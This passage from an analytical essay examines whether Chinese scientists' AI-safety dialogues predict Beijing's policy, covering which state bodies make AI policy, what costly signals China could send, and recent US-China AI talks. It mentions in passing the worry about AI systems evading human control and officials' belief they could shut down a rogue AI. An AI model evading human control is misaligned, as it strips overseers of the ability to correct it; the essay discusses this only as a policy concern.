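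| Agreement to start AI talks, May 2026 | Fu's speech in Munich, February 2026 | Yes | Participants, though the governments had already met in 2024 |
| Foreign ministry's "fearmongering" remark, September 2026 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No | Participants, by 11 months |
| Chen's essay, September 2026 | Shanghai statement, July 2025 | Little, because Chen puts political security first | Participants on loss of control; the state on political security |
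| Regular talks and incident channel, September 2026 | Venice statement, September 2024 | Partial, because there is no international body or verification | Participants, by two years |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | On the scale of the danger, but not on a halt | Participants, by 13 months |

The participants' statements came before Beijing's actions in nearly every row, but this is partly because of how the table was made. Participants have signed statements regularly since 2023, so almost anything Beijing does on AI safety now will match an earlier statement.

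The dialogues look less predictive over a longer timeline. In 2021 Xue and Zeng's expert committee at the science ministry published ethical norms in which it told developers to keep AI under human control at all times. The same Chinese phrase appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, and in the *Qiushi* essay. Sheehan thinks the committee's documents influenced the wording of Xi's initiative. If he is right, Xue and Zeng may have influenced official language, but through a government committee and before IDAIS existed. Human control was already policy when Xue called for it at a dialogue in 2024, so his statement gave foreign listeners no advance notice of a change.

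Scientists and officials may also have reached similar conclusions from the same evidence. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the state security ministry, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Concordia AI's summary shows that the institute relied on the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, and on Anthropic's Mythos model. Chinese officials could have learned about the danger from either source without reading an IDAIS statement. To show that a dialogue influenced policy, a researcher would need more direct evidence, such as an official's account of why a document changed or a draft that contained a participant's proposal.

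The disagreement over slowing down is more informative than the agreements. If Xue and Zeng had signed the superintelligence statement on Beijing's instructions, in order to slow down American companies, it would be hard to explain why the foreign ministry attacked Amodei's proposal when it could easily have praised him. Beijing may want only the United States to slow down, and object to coordination because it would bind China too, but even then it could have welcomed the American half of the proposal. The episode is therefore evidence against the view that the two men were speaking for Beijing, but it doesn't rule that view out.

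It also shows that participants' statements can be poor predictors of state policy. A prediction of Beijing's position based on the superintelligence statement would have been wrong. Zhou Bowen's view that safety and capability should advance at the same rate would have been a much better guide, since it is close to what Xi said about the horse. This does not mean that Zhou persuaded Xi, because the Party had for years been telling officials to balance development and security, and the director of a state-backed laboratory has good reason to take a position consistent with the Party's.

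American scientists' statements would be no better a guide to American policy. Max Tegmark heads the institute that organised the superintelligence statement, and less than a year later Trump was denouncing efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy". Tegmark doesn't make American policy, so the mismatch is no reason to think he was insincere or secretly worked for the White House. Xue and Zeng don't make Chinese policy either.

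### Who makes AI policy in China

Sheehan wrote his guide to help American officials decide whom to approach in China. The guide also shows how far the participants are from the main decisions. The table lists each body's role, as he describes it, and its known connections to the dialogues.

| Body | Role in AI policy | Connection to the dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding rules on AI | Some scientists and companies contributed to standards for testing models |
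| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency | Coordinates AI policy across ministries and leads the "AI+" plan to spread the use of AI | Reportedly oversees CnAISDA, the network of Chinese safety institutions |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on science and funds major projects | Xue chairs its expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng is a member |
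| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Handles industrial uses of AI and much of the technical work behind the rules | Runs CAICT, a founding member of CnAISDA |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Conducts AI diplomacy, which its arms control department coordinates | Fu was a vice minister until 2013 |

Party commissions and senior leaders outrank these bodies. The CAC, for example, serves as the office of a commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Sheehan warns that outsiders struggle to understand the internal politics and that parts of his account are informed speculation. The NDRC's coordinating role was never formalized, and he could not confirm how it works.

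The participants' clearest formal connection is to the science ministry, which led early Chinese work on AI. Since a reorganisation in 2023, the ministry's role in regulating AI at home has been largely indirect. It still advises the leadership on where the technology is heading, so Xue and Zeng may be able to get a warning to senior leaders. They are less well placed to know whether the CAC will make a rule in response.

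Sheehan finds that throughout the system, the people best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power, and that powerful officials often lack the experience or inclination to talk to foreigners. The CAC is the best example, because it has the most authority over testing but deals mainly with domestic matters. Fluent English and many foreign contacts may therefore indicate that a participant is not close to the people who make decisions.

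Lee reaches a similar conclusion. She finds a real community in China working on extreme risks, but thinks it has far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. The "AI+" plan, which gives an idea of the industrial side's priorities, aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These targets give ministries and local officials a reason to resist anything that might slow adoption. They still do not rule out limits on frontier AI, because a government could restrict a few very powerful models while encouraging everyone to use ordinary ones.

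Officials may also fear loss of control less than the scientists do, because they trust their own power to intervene. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and rounding up those responsible. If officials believe this would work, they can agree with Yao that the danger exists and still see no need to slow down.

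### What would count as a costly signal

Several acts would be much stronger evidence than another joint statement:

- **Delaying a Chinese model.** Beijing could stop a leading company from releasing a model because it might help someone make a pathogen or evade human control. The company would lose sales, and China might fall further behind.
- **Allowing inspection.** Foreign experts could check how a Chinese data centre was training a model. This would cost Beijing secrecy, as the American seismic instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site cost Moscow.
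- **Reporting an embarrassing incident.** Beijing could tell Washington about a serious failure at a Chinese laboratory before outsiders discovered it.
- **Passing a specific law.** A law that defined a dangerous capability and punished developers for crossing the line would be harder to abandon than a general principle, especially if state media publicised it at home.

When China gives something up, the reason matters as much as the size of the sacrifice. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy with a licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he attributed the lack of orders to China's effort to build its own chip industry. Passing up good chips is a sacrifice and probably slows some Chinese developers, but a government determined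 to win the AI race might do the same thing, so it is weak evidence of a willingness to accept limits. Similarly, if the CAC held back a model for discussing Taiwan too freely, the developer would suffer a loss, but foreigners would learn nothing about China's view of catastrophic risk.

The new official talks have produced no publicly known costly signal. He Lifeng, the vice-premier who usually negotiates with Bessent, discussed AI with him in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave no details of what they said. China's commerce ministry described the discussion as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Sheehan had considered He Lifeng the most logical counterpart for Bessent, so the talks at least involve someone with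 power.

The September agreement required little of either government. The incident channel could become important, but Beijing is not obliged to use it, and would show serious commitment only when it first reported an incident that was damaging to itself. The two governments do not even use the same terms. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

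The most striking result so far also rests on an American account, which is a reason for caution. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In one description he said the commitment covers "any military decisions", and in another only the launch of a "major military operation", which would leave out most of what an autonomous drone does. He did not mention any definition or way to check compliance. China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little, according to jacquesthibs.

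The official talks in Geneva in 2024 led later that year to an agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had supported the same principle, which makes it the closest match between an unofficial dialogue and a joint commitment by the two presidents. But neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, so both gave up little by agreeing. A similar promise about all military decisions would restrict the PLA much more, if Beijing meant it and other countries could verify it.

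Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. A day earlier, Trump had opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, while Xi had urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. That would be useful, but sharing a method is a much smaller concession than sharing the results. The dialogue's next session was due in November, and neither government appears to have published an account of it.

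Beijing might also be willing to accept limits but hold back the concessions that would show it. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that China has learned not to fulfil its side of a promise all at once and will do so "step by step". AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), which carries his remarks, reports that China is on track to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has made only a fraction of the other farm purchases. Holding back concessions gives Beijing leverage if Washington becomes tougher, as it did on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, when new American restrictions on access to AI chips took effect.

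The lack of a costly signal so far should therefore only slightly lower an estimate of the chance that Beijing would accept limits. Suppose the official in the earlier example thinks the chance of such a signal in the first three months of talks is 10 per cent if Beijing would accept limits and 2 per cent if it would not. Three months without one would lower the official's estimate from 30 to about 28 per cent. Several years of talks without one would be much stronger evidence that Beijing is unwilling.
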